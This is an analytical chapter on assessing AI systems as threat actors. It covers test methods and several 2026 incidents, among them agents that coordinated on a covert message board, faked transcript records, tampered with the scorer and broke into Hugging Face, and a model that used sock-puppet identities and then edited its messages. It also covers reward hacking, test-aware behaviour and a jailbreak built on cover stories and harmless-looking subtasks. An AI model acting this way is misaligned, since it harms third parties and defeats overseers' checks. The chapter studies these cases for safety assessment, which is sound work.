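Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote roughly 500 short descriptions of possible events and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like a preference.

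They then gave each outcome a utility with some random variation, and chose the values that best explained the answers. If outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance v_x, the chance that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(v_x + v_y))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, much as the logistic function does. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the formula gives Φ(0.6/0.6), or about 84%. The formula is close to the quantal response model of human attackers.

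A model that answered at random would produce many cycles, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger and more capable models had fewer cycles, and that a single set of utilities explained their choices better. Some of the preferences were disturbing. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, based on its choices between different numbers of lives in different countries.

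The answers this method collects are closer to survey responses than to revealed preferences. A shopper who buys apples spends money on them, but a model that answers "A" gives up nothing, and its answer affects no one. The forced choice also prevents a model from saying that it values the lives equally, so a slight leaning in its answers can produce a striking exchange rate.

Surveys of language models are also sensitive to wording. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' preferences related to culture varied a great deal with the format of the question. In April 2026, AISI reported that the phrasing of a user's message affects sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mazeika and colleagues, however, tried translations and rewordings, and the utilities they measured were fairly stable. Stable answers to a questionnaire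 show only that the model answers that kind of question consistently. An assessor still has to find out whether a model that claims to value its own survival would act to protect it.

### How hard a system pursues a goal

Another tendency that matters for almost every threat model is how fully a system uses its abilities to reach its given goal. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) call this goal-directedness in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. A low score on a task could mean that a model lacks the necessary skills or that it didn't fully use them. To separate the two, they first tested the skills on smaller subtasks and worked out how well a model with those skills should do on the whole task.

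In one setting, a model builds towers from blocks whose heights it has to measure, and the measurements are imprecise. It can do better by measuring each block several times, which is tedious but not difficult. In simplified form, the score is:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its skills allow − random result)

Suppose random choices would give a tower of 20 centimetres, and the model has the skill to build one of 60 but builds one of 50. It gains 30 of the 40 centimetres it could have gained over random choices, so its goal-directedness is 30/40, or 0.75. A weaker model that can reach only 40 centimetres, and does, scores 1.

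Most of the models in the study were not fully goal-directed. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and urging them to try harder had only a moderate effect. The models date from early 2025, so the scores are probably out of date, but the method is still useful because it can show that a system failed a dangerous-capability test partly because it lacked persistence, which a later version might have.

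Persistence helps up to a point. An agent that gives up too early leaves the bills unpaid, and one that never gives up may start looking for ways around the owner's controls. The block task can't detect the second problem because it gives the model no harmful way to build a higher tower. To measure that tendency, testers need a setting where breaking the rules would help the model complete the task.

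### Counting harmful actions

AISI got such a measurement by accident, from the July 2026 hacking tests in which agents with internet access acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one challenge by seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in ten of the runs.

The most serious was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

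Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. But this average depends on which models AISI happened to test most often:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The intervals assume that the runs are independent, but these runs were not. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents used them. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Runs that share a cause tend to go wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. If the 122 runs provided only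 as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval for the overall rate would widen to about 3% to 18%.

The rate also comes from an unusual setting. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and the task was very hard. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several they couldn't, but not what they could use the internet for. An employee given the same instructions would probably have known not to deceive strangers. Still, an assessor can't use 8.2% as the chance that an agent will attack someone while sorting a company's invoices.

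### The same model, opposite results

AISI then built a simulation to study this kind of behaviour without involving real people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI changed the prompt to limit the model to a list of local systems.

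Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra would have scored as the most careful of the three on a test that counted only requests for permission.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two newer models the other way round.

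| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's "honeypot", a hard or impossible hacking task | How often the model went beyond its scope | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks | Warnings of higher-severity misbehaviour | 73 | 34 |

The honeypot figures come from noze. OpenAI built that test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The warning counts come from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which also reports that Astra received fewer warnings than Sol overall but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work.

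These results could all be correct, because Astra may respect boundaries that resemble those in its training and miss ones that look different. OpenAI designed its honeypot in response to a known incident, so a model trained with that incident in mind might do well on it without becoming more careful in general. AISI's simulation has the same weakness because it is also based on a past incident. AISI says that finding new kinds of failure remains an unsolved problem.

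Ability also affects these rates. A completed attack requires a system that is both willing to attack and good enough to succeed:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Two models that differ only in skill could have rates of completed attacks much like those of Astra and Sol. If both attempt an attack in 30% of runs, and one succeeds in 97% of its attempts and the other in 20%, they will complete attacks in 29% and 6% of runs. Astra may well be more willing to attack than Sol, but completed attacks alone can't establish this, so testers should report attempts separately.

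When figures conflict, an assessor should give most weight to the setting closest to the system's intended use. For an agent that will write code inside a company, the 54,218 coding tasks are probably the better guide. For an agent that will test network security with internet access, AISI's simulation is more relevant, and Astra's record is worrying.

### When the system recognises the test

Another weakness of all these figures is that a system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. It can change a system's behaviour even if the system is unsure that it is being tested or doesn't mention it.

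One way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model records of conversations and tasks and ask which came from tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 examples in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people and 0.5 for guessing. Both the models and the people recognised tests more easily when the examples involved agents using tools, which is unfortunate because agent tests matter most for assessing harmful action.

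A model that can recognise a test when asked might not consider the possibility otherwise, so testers also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that this happened in about 13% of the conversations in an automated set of behaviour tests. That figure is probably a lower limit on how often the model recognised a test, since a model can do so without writing it down.

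Agents can also go looking for clues. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. In April 2026, AISI reported that the agent had identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

There is experimental evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI models for covert rule-breaking. Making the models more aware that they were being tested reduced the rule-breaking, and making them less aware increased it. Part of the improvement that developers see after safety training may therefore come from models getting better at noticing tests.

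The opposite effect is also possible. A system that thinks it is in a simulation may attack freely because it believes that nobody will be hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. Suppose two systems each believe they are in a test in half of their runs:

| | Harmful actions when it believes it is in a test | Harmful actions when it believes the setting is real | Rate the testers see | Rate in real use, if it recognises real use |
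|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, on its best behaviour in tests | 2% | 14% | 8% | 14% |
| System B, careless in simulations | 14% | 2% | 8% | 2% |

The testers measure the same 8% for both systems, although A is seven times as dangerous as B in real use. They could sort the runs by whether the output mentions being tested, but this works only if the output accurately shows whether the system recognized the test.

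A test of Mythos 5 gives a reason to doubt that. During one of Anthropic's security tests, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic notes that there was clear evidence it was on the real internet, and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. Anthropic then edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real and had the model continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked.

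Even if the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation, that would not be very reassuring. System B is safe only if it can tell when its actions have real consequences, and a model that mistakes the real internet for a simulation will behave on it as it does in tests.

AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its 29.2% figure for Astra, and OpenAI names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its own, more favourable results. Neither knows how large the effect is or, for some tests, whether it raises or lowers the result. A confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because repeating the same recognisable test would only give a more precise estimate of how the system behaves in that test.

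Testers can reduce the problem by using tasks from real work, as OpenAI did with its internal coding tasks, or by editing records, as Anthropic did. But harmful actions are rare in ordinary work. Astra's 34 warnings in 54,218 tasks are about one in 1,600. A tester who ran 100 tasks of that kind would have a 94% chance of seeing no warnings, so realistic tests have to be very large before a clean result means much.

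## Working out why a system chose an action

To predict what a system will do outside a particular test, an assessor needs some idea of why it took harmful actions in that test, as well as how often it took them.

Suppose the agent that pays a small firm's bills can spend up to $5,000 without approval. A bill for $8,000 arrives, and the agent settles it with two payments of $4,000. It may have misread the instruction as a limit on each payment. It may have been pursuing a score, if its developer trained it by rewarding it for every bill it cleared. Or it may have a lasting aim, such as keeping control of the money, that it would pursue in any job. These explanations predict different behaviour once the situation changes.

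| Explanation | The owner explains that the limit covers the whole bill | Clearing bills no longer earns a score | The agent gets a different job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | It stops splitting bills | It goes on splitting them | Little reason to expect trouble |
| Pursuit of a score | It may look for another way to clear the bill | It stops, unless splitting has become a habit | It takes shortcuts that raise its new score |
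| Lasting aim | It may stop only while the owner is checking | It goes on splitting them | It looks for new ways to keep control |

The explanations can overlap. A model may keep a habit that earned it high scores in training even when it is no longer being scored, and from the outside this can look much like a lasting aim. Assessors try to tell the explanations apart by reading what the system wrote, changing its situation and taking measurements inside the model.

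### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the payment agent wrote that each payment was under the limit and therefore allowed, it probably misread the rule. If it wrote that the owner would object but the bill would count as cleared, it knew the rule and broke it. The payments look identical in both cases, so the text provides evidence about the agent's reasons that the payments can't. Investigators can also check the text against what the agent did next.

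However, a model's written reasoning can leave out the consideration that determined its action, or give a respectable reason for something the model would have done anyway. Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation may be an example. Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence, as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down and training shapes what they write.

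### Changing the situation

Assessors can test an explanation by changing one thing and running the task again. Suppose the payment agent splits the bill in 40 of 100 runs. It still does so in 38 after the owner clarifies the limit, but in only five after the developer tells it that cleared bills no longer count towards its score. It then seems unlikely that the agent misread the limit, and much more likely that it split the bill to raise its score.

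This method doesn't depend on what the agent writes, but it works only if the change affects just one thing. A message about scoring might also alert the agent that it is being tested, which might make it behave better. The assessor also needs access to the same model and enough runs to distinguish a real effect from chance.

### Measurements inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works, and researchers with access to the model can record them. They often train a "probe", a small program that looks for a particular pattern in those numbers. For the payment agent, they could collect cases in which it recognizes that a payment breaks a rule and cases in which it interprets the payment as allowed, and train the probe to tell them apart. If the probe detects the rule-breaking pattern when the agent splits the $8,000 bill, misreading becomes a less likely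 explanation, even if the agent wrote nothing about the rule.

Finding a pattern doesn't prove that it influenced the action. To test that, researchers can suppress the pattern while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that recognising tests accounted for part of its good behaviour.

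A probe's reliability depends on the examples used to train it. The one for the payment agent might respond to any mention of rules, whether or not the agent knows it is breaking one. A probe for a lasting aim is even harder to build, because researchers have few confirmed examples to train it on. The investigators in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiment also examined internal activity, with little success.

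### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to capture a flag by exploiting a known flaw in a piece of software. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which means many agents had an impossible task.

The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they could install software from an internal server, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task worked out that it could leave messages there for others. Over the next few days about 1,200 agents used this "message board" to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found a way onto the internet.

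On 10 July an agent found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts, which someone had exposed online. The next day the agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been using the board for at least four hours. Early on 12 July many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons that remain unclear. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week later.

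About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with the usual filters against hacking switched off.

The first explanation to spread was that the agents wanted answers that would let them pass the test. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been searching Hugging Face's data for these answers, without malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

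### How METR reached its explanation

A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a different explanation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

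Misread instructions explain little of these findings. The task instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and METR found none that concluded the attack was part of it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same problem but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

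Wanting to steal the answers doesn't explain their actions well either, because within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. Many were also confident that their task was impossible, which would mean Hugging Face had no legitimate solution.

They went on because they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in another way. So they wanted to make a stolen flag look legitimate. They tried to replace the target software with an easier version, tamper with their own records and interfere with the scoring. METR believes these projects made up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack.

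This work led to the attack. Agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other attempts at the test, which might show how the scorer worked. Some also thought that part of the scorer, or the software they were meant to exploit, might be reachable through the company's servers.

To check this interpretation, METR had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new recruits. The model could give each agent several labels.

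| Reason the agent expressed | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the software it was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

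The first two reasons are almost equally common, so the model also assigned each agent a main reason. This was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30.

The agents' behaviour also supports this conclusion. Some agents that were about to finish left behind small programs to report on the scorer once it started checking their work. The reports came too late to help the agents that sent them, and a fault in the programs could have made those agents fail. One leading coordinator asked other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the test's machines. They found none, and the coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ended soon afterwards.

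The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it days earlier and received full marks. The incident therefore involved both pursuit of a score and a misunderstanding of how OpenAI would mark the test, not of what it allowed.

### How sure METR was

METR wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the scorer worked. METR did not have time to check the 100 classifications carefully, and it considered the two leading motives hard to separate because an agent might want another agent's records for either purpose. If every label were right and the agents were independent, 60 out of 100 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. But the agents were reading the same messages, and labelling errors could affect the result more than chance.

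The labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR relied on it because most transcripts were extremely long. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen passwords to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

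The records also had gaps. METR got about 285 transcripts on its first two visits, which covered only around 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. METR didn't learn that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts until its third visit, when it had the larger set. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked tool results. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and it can't rule out that others were better hidden.

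The written reasoning is worth taking seriously in this case because the agents went to great lengths to disguise their actions from the scorer, yet wrote out their plans for doing so. METR looked for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. METR suggests that the agents may have learned to disregard the possibility of scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought.

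### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, puts more weight on cheating. It says the agents tried to find solutions online, and calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. But OpenAI's shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agrees with METR that most agents already had the correct flag and kept going because of their mistaken belief about the scorer.

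The reason for an action affects what a developer should fix. If agents break into other companies to steal answers, hiding the answers better might stop them. If they already have the answers and break in to find out how the scorer works, hiding the answers better would do little, and giving them a way to report that a task is impossible might help more.

OpenAI also compared agents in different situations. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This is good evidence that being stuck contributed to the behaviour, but a stuck agent might look for either answers or information about the scorer, so the comparison doesn't show which of these the agents were looking for.

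Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. They may have become more willing to break rules as they ran out of legitimate ideas, or they may have had more time to find the board.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with an aim strong enough to appear in every setting. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. It also doesn't rule out an aim that the model pursues only when it expects to get away with it.

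OpenAI also found that, during training, an agent copying a software library had broken into the place where the original was stored, submitted an exact copy and received a reward. Attempts to access systems outside the task became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The agents may therefore have already had a habit of cheating, which the impossible tasks in the test then triggered.

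Before its report came out, METR had called for investigations of such incidents to examine training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder. METR's own investigation at OpenAI covered neither. METR could not have tested the second question on the main model anyway, because OpenAI had locked the model away after the incident.

### Whether to call it scheming

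Researchers use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on scheming risks repeating the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1970s. Those scientists were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. In one project, a chimpanzee called Nim seemed to make sentences in sign language, but the project's leader later studied the videos and concluded that Nim was largely copying his teachers.

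Many passages in the Hugging Face transcripts invite the same mistake. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early for an experiment that would help the others. It believed that it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the flag, other agents were pressing it to agree, and OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate. METR describes reasoning of this kind as "peer altruism", but altruism would help explain the decision only if the agent also gave up runs that it expected to succeed.

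METR counted how often agents expressed each reason, rather than only collecting anecdotes. This doesn't fully answer the criticism from Summerfield and colleagues, because another AI model chose the labels, and it may be as likely as a person to read motives into a text.

One reply to people who object to words such as "want" and "believe" is that using them is justified when they help predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program can usefully assume that it wants to win and will take an undefended queen, without deciding whether it has feelings about the game.

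By this standard, we can reasonably say that the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Together with their mistaken belief, this explains why they kept going after they had the flag, when we would expect agents that wanted only the answers to stop. It also explains why some ran experiments that could only produce information about the scorer.

"Scheming" fits the evidence less well, because it predicts that agents will hide what they are doing from the people responsible for them. METR found only rare, weak signs that agents reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans, and the clearest examples involved deceiving Hugging Face, not OpenAI. However, no agent tried to warn a human, and only three to six considered it. Agents that hid their aims well would also have left few signs for METR to find.

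METR wrote its description after reading the transcripts, so the description's fit with them is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. To test a prediction, researchers could give agents impossible tasks in a sealed environment and tell half of them, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If METR is right, most of that half should submit the flag and stop, while the others keep looking for ways to fool the scorer.

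## Comparing AI systems with human adversaries

Security analysts have decades of records about human attackers, but only a few records of AI systems that attacked someone without instructions. An assessor can apply some of what analysts know about people to an AI system, as long as the system resembles a person in the relevant respect. For example, a gang that attacks a hospital will probably give up once the attack costs more than the ransom is worth, but an agent whose developer pays for its computing time doesn't have that reason to stop.

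### The Diamond Model with an AI system as the adversary

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, tried such a comparison by filling in the four corners of the Diamond Model for two imagined AI systems. One is an agent that escapes from its developer and gathers resources. The other is a system that an institution adopts and that then exceeds its role. In their example of the second, a defence ministry lets an AI system manage military supplies. The system reroutes them to improve its efficiency figures and gives its overseers plausible explanations, and troops at the front later run short.

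| Corner | Agent that seeks power | System that exceeds its role |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A frontier agent, perhaps with copies, that protects itself because this helps it reach its goal | An authorised system that pursues the targets it was given |
| Capability | Writes code, plans and sends convincing messages; gains ability as it gains computing power | Makes many decisions with little oversight and can justify them; becomes costly to override |
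| Infrastructure | Cloud computers, accounts with AI providers, money | The institution's own systems |
| Victim | The developer first, then cloud providers and the public | The institution, then its suppliers and the public |

Current systems already have every ability the institutional case requires. Bollinger and colleagues point to an incident at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, when a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. In a case like this there is no intruder to find, so the analyst has to judge whether authorised actions still serve the institution, which is both the victim and the agent's operator.

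The researchers also interviewed 14 specialists, who disagreed about how much the human models help. One called the comparison "more restrictive than helpful". Decades of political history can help analysts infer what a newly discovered Russian-backed group wants, but they have no such history for an escaped AI system. Another specialist thought the capability and infrastructure corners were still a good place to start. Bollinger and colleagues add that a system inside a ministry has plenty of context, including its assigned targets and the people it reports to.

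Bollinger and colleagues published in June 2026, when nobody had confirmed a real incident of the kind they described. The attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later, in July, only partly matches their power-seeking agent. As in their scenario, the agents started on their developer's computers and used other people's passwords. But METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test's scorer worked, an explanation that doesn't involve self-preservation. Bollinger and colleagues expected such an agent to have no associates or communications for investigators to trace, but the July agents left a shared message board full of evidence. They also expected victims to be incidental, but the agents chose Hugging Face for the useful information they expected to find there.

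The Diamond Model allows analysts to leave a corner blank until they have evidence. For an AI system, it is probably safest to leave the motive blank until then.

### Agents against professional hackers

Direct contests avoid some of this guesswork because the person and the system attempt the same task. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professional penetration testers with several AI agents. Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the flaws. In the study, the testers and the agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines.

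The researchers also built their own agent software, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises the work and assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate component checks each finding before submission. They compared the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run with the professionals' work. Flaws earned more points for being serious and for taking more skill to find and exploit.

| Entrant | Place among the 15 that found anything | Valid findings | Score | Cost per hour |
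|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | $18 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | Not reported |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 of 3 | 25.4 | About $60 |

The professionals' hourly cost is based on the average US salary for the job. The study's abstract mentions ARTEMIS's second place and a cost of $18 an hour, but these refer to different versions. The version that came second cost about as much as a professional. The cheaper version was the best value, at about 29 points per $100, compared with 16 for the more expensive version and 19 for the best professional, assuming ten hours' work. None of these figures includes the wages of the researcher who watched the agents and could stop them.

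ARTEMIS benefited from working on several things at once. When a scan found something interesting, it sent a sub-agent to investigate, and at one point it had eight running. By contrast, one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

The contest was more realistic than a simulated network, but it favoured attackers because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for work that usually takes one or two weeks, and there were too few participants for reliable statistical comparisons. The models date from 2025, so the ranking probably understates what agents could do by late 2026.

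### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

Persuasion matters to an assessor because an attacker can sometimes talk a person into giving access that no software flaw would provide. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

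| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

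The debaters helped choose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI model and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the model but did not close it.

The model lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

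Much of the apparent advantage in skill therefore probably came from speed and volume. An assessor shouldn't assume the same advantage in a setting that limits both, such as an exchange of short text messages.

In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI model raised the average donation by 21p and professional canvassers raised it by 7p. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years, but the canvassers were used to talking to donors, so text chat may not have suited them.

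The changes in opinion mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters much more for a campaign to change votes next year than for an attacker who needs one employee to approve one payment today. Neither experiment tested anything like that request, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers.

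### When people direct the agents

In some attacks, people make the main decisions and AI agents do most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

The group chose the targets. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People approved the main steps, such as moving from research to attack and deciding which data to take. The group got past the model's training against harmful requests by claiming to work for legitimate security companies and dividing the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

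Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. That figure doesn't measure responsibility for the attack, which would not have happened if people had not chosen the targets. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a stage that a person reviewed in two to ten minutes. At that rate, one person could in principle supervise 24 to 30 such stages at once, so the number of people involved is a poor measure of the operation's size.

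The people still had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic is reporting on its own product and could see only what happened on its own service, so outsiders can't easily check the 80–90% figure.

An assessor should describe this case as misuse, with the group as the threat actor and the model as part of its capability. The group supplied the motive, and the model's relevant propensity was to accept a cover story.

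The same description can apply even when nobody approves the steps. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that researchers at the security company Symantec had captured the instructions for an agent designed to take up to 100,000 malicious actions without approval. The agent would use other people's AI models, which it would reach through unprotected servers or stolen access keys, so the victims would pay for the computing and the attackers would avoid having their own accounts banned.

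The researchers caught the agent with a decoy server that didn't run the agent's tools, so they learned what its designers intended but not whether it worked. A person still set the agent's goal. It would also become a loss-of-control case if the agent went on to do something its operators did not want and could not stop.

### Person and system side by side

The table compares a human attacker with an AI system acting without instructions to attack. Some of the evidence comes from contests and misuse, because there are few cases of AI systems attacking on their own.

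| | Person or group | AI system | Evidence about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Usually has the basic skills of a trade before the advanced ones | May do expert work and fail at something easy | ARTEMIS beat nine of ten professionals but missed a flaw that eight of them found |
| Speed | Hours or days for many steps | Often much faster | Anthropic recorded several requests per second |
| Number of copies | Recruiting and training take months | As many as computing power and permissions allow | About 1,200 agents shared the July message board |
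| Cost | About $60 an hour for a US penetration tester | Varies with the model and the task | ARTEMIS cost $18 or $59 an hour; GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 |
| Money and infrastructure | Has an identity, a computer and perhaps a bank account | Uses what its operator provides, or has to obtain its own | The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers |
| Persistence | Needs sleep, but can pursue an aim for years | Needs no rest, but stops when its run ends or it loses access | Bollinger and colleagues cite an agent that was active on a code-hosting site for 56 hours without a break |
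| Motive | Often clear from money, politics or past behaviour | Depends on training, instructions and situation | About 60 of 100 July agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer |
| Response to deterrence | May fear prison, exposure or retaliation | Unclear | The July agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer |
| Traces left | Contacts, habits, payments and technical records | Logs held by the developer or cloud provider, and sometimes written reasoning | METR read about 1,300 transcripts |

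The evidence on deterrence is the weakest. Deterrence works when an actor expects a punishment and cares enough about it to hold back. The threat of prison doesn't deter an AI system, though the threat of a lower score or loss of access may. In July, the prospect of a failing mark for cheating made the agents' behaviour worse. If a system thinks it can avoid a penalty, the penalty may encourage it to hide what it did. The people behind the espionage campaign could still fear arrest, so deterrence may work better when people are in charge.

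The traces are more useful, but mostly to organisations with privileged access. An outside investigator can notice 56 hours of continuous activity, which no person could manage, but a specialist interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues warned that someone could instruct an agent to work only during office hours.

### Why tiers mislead

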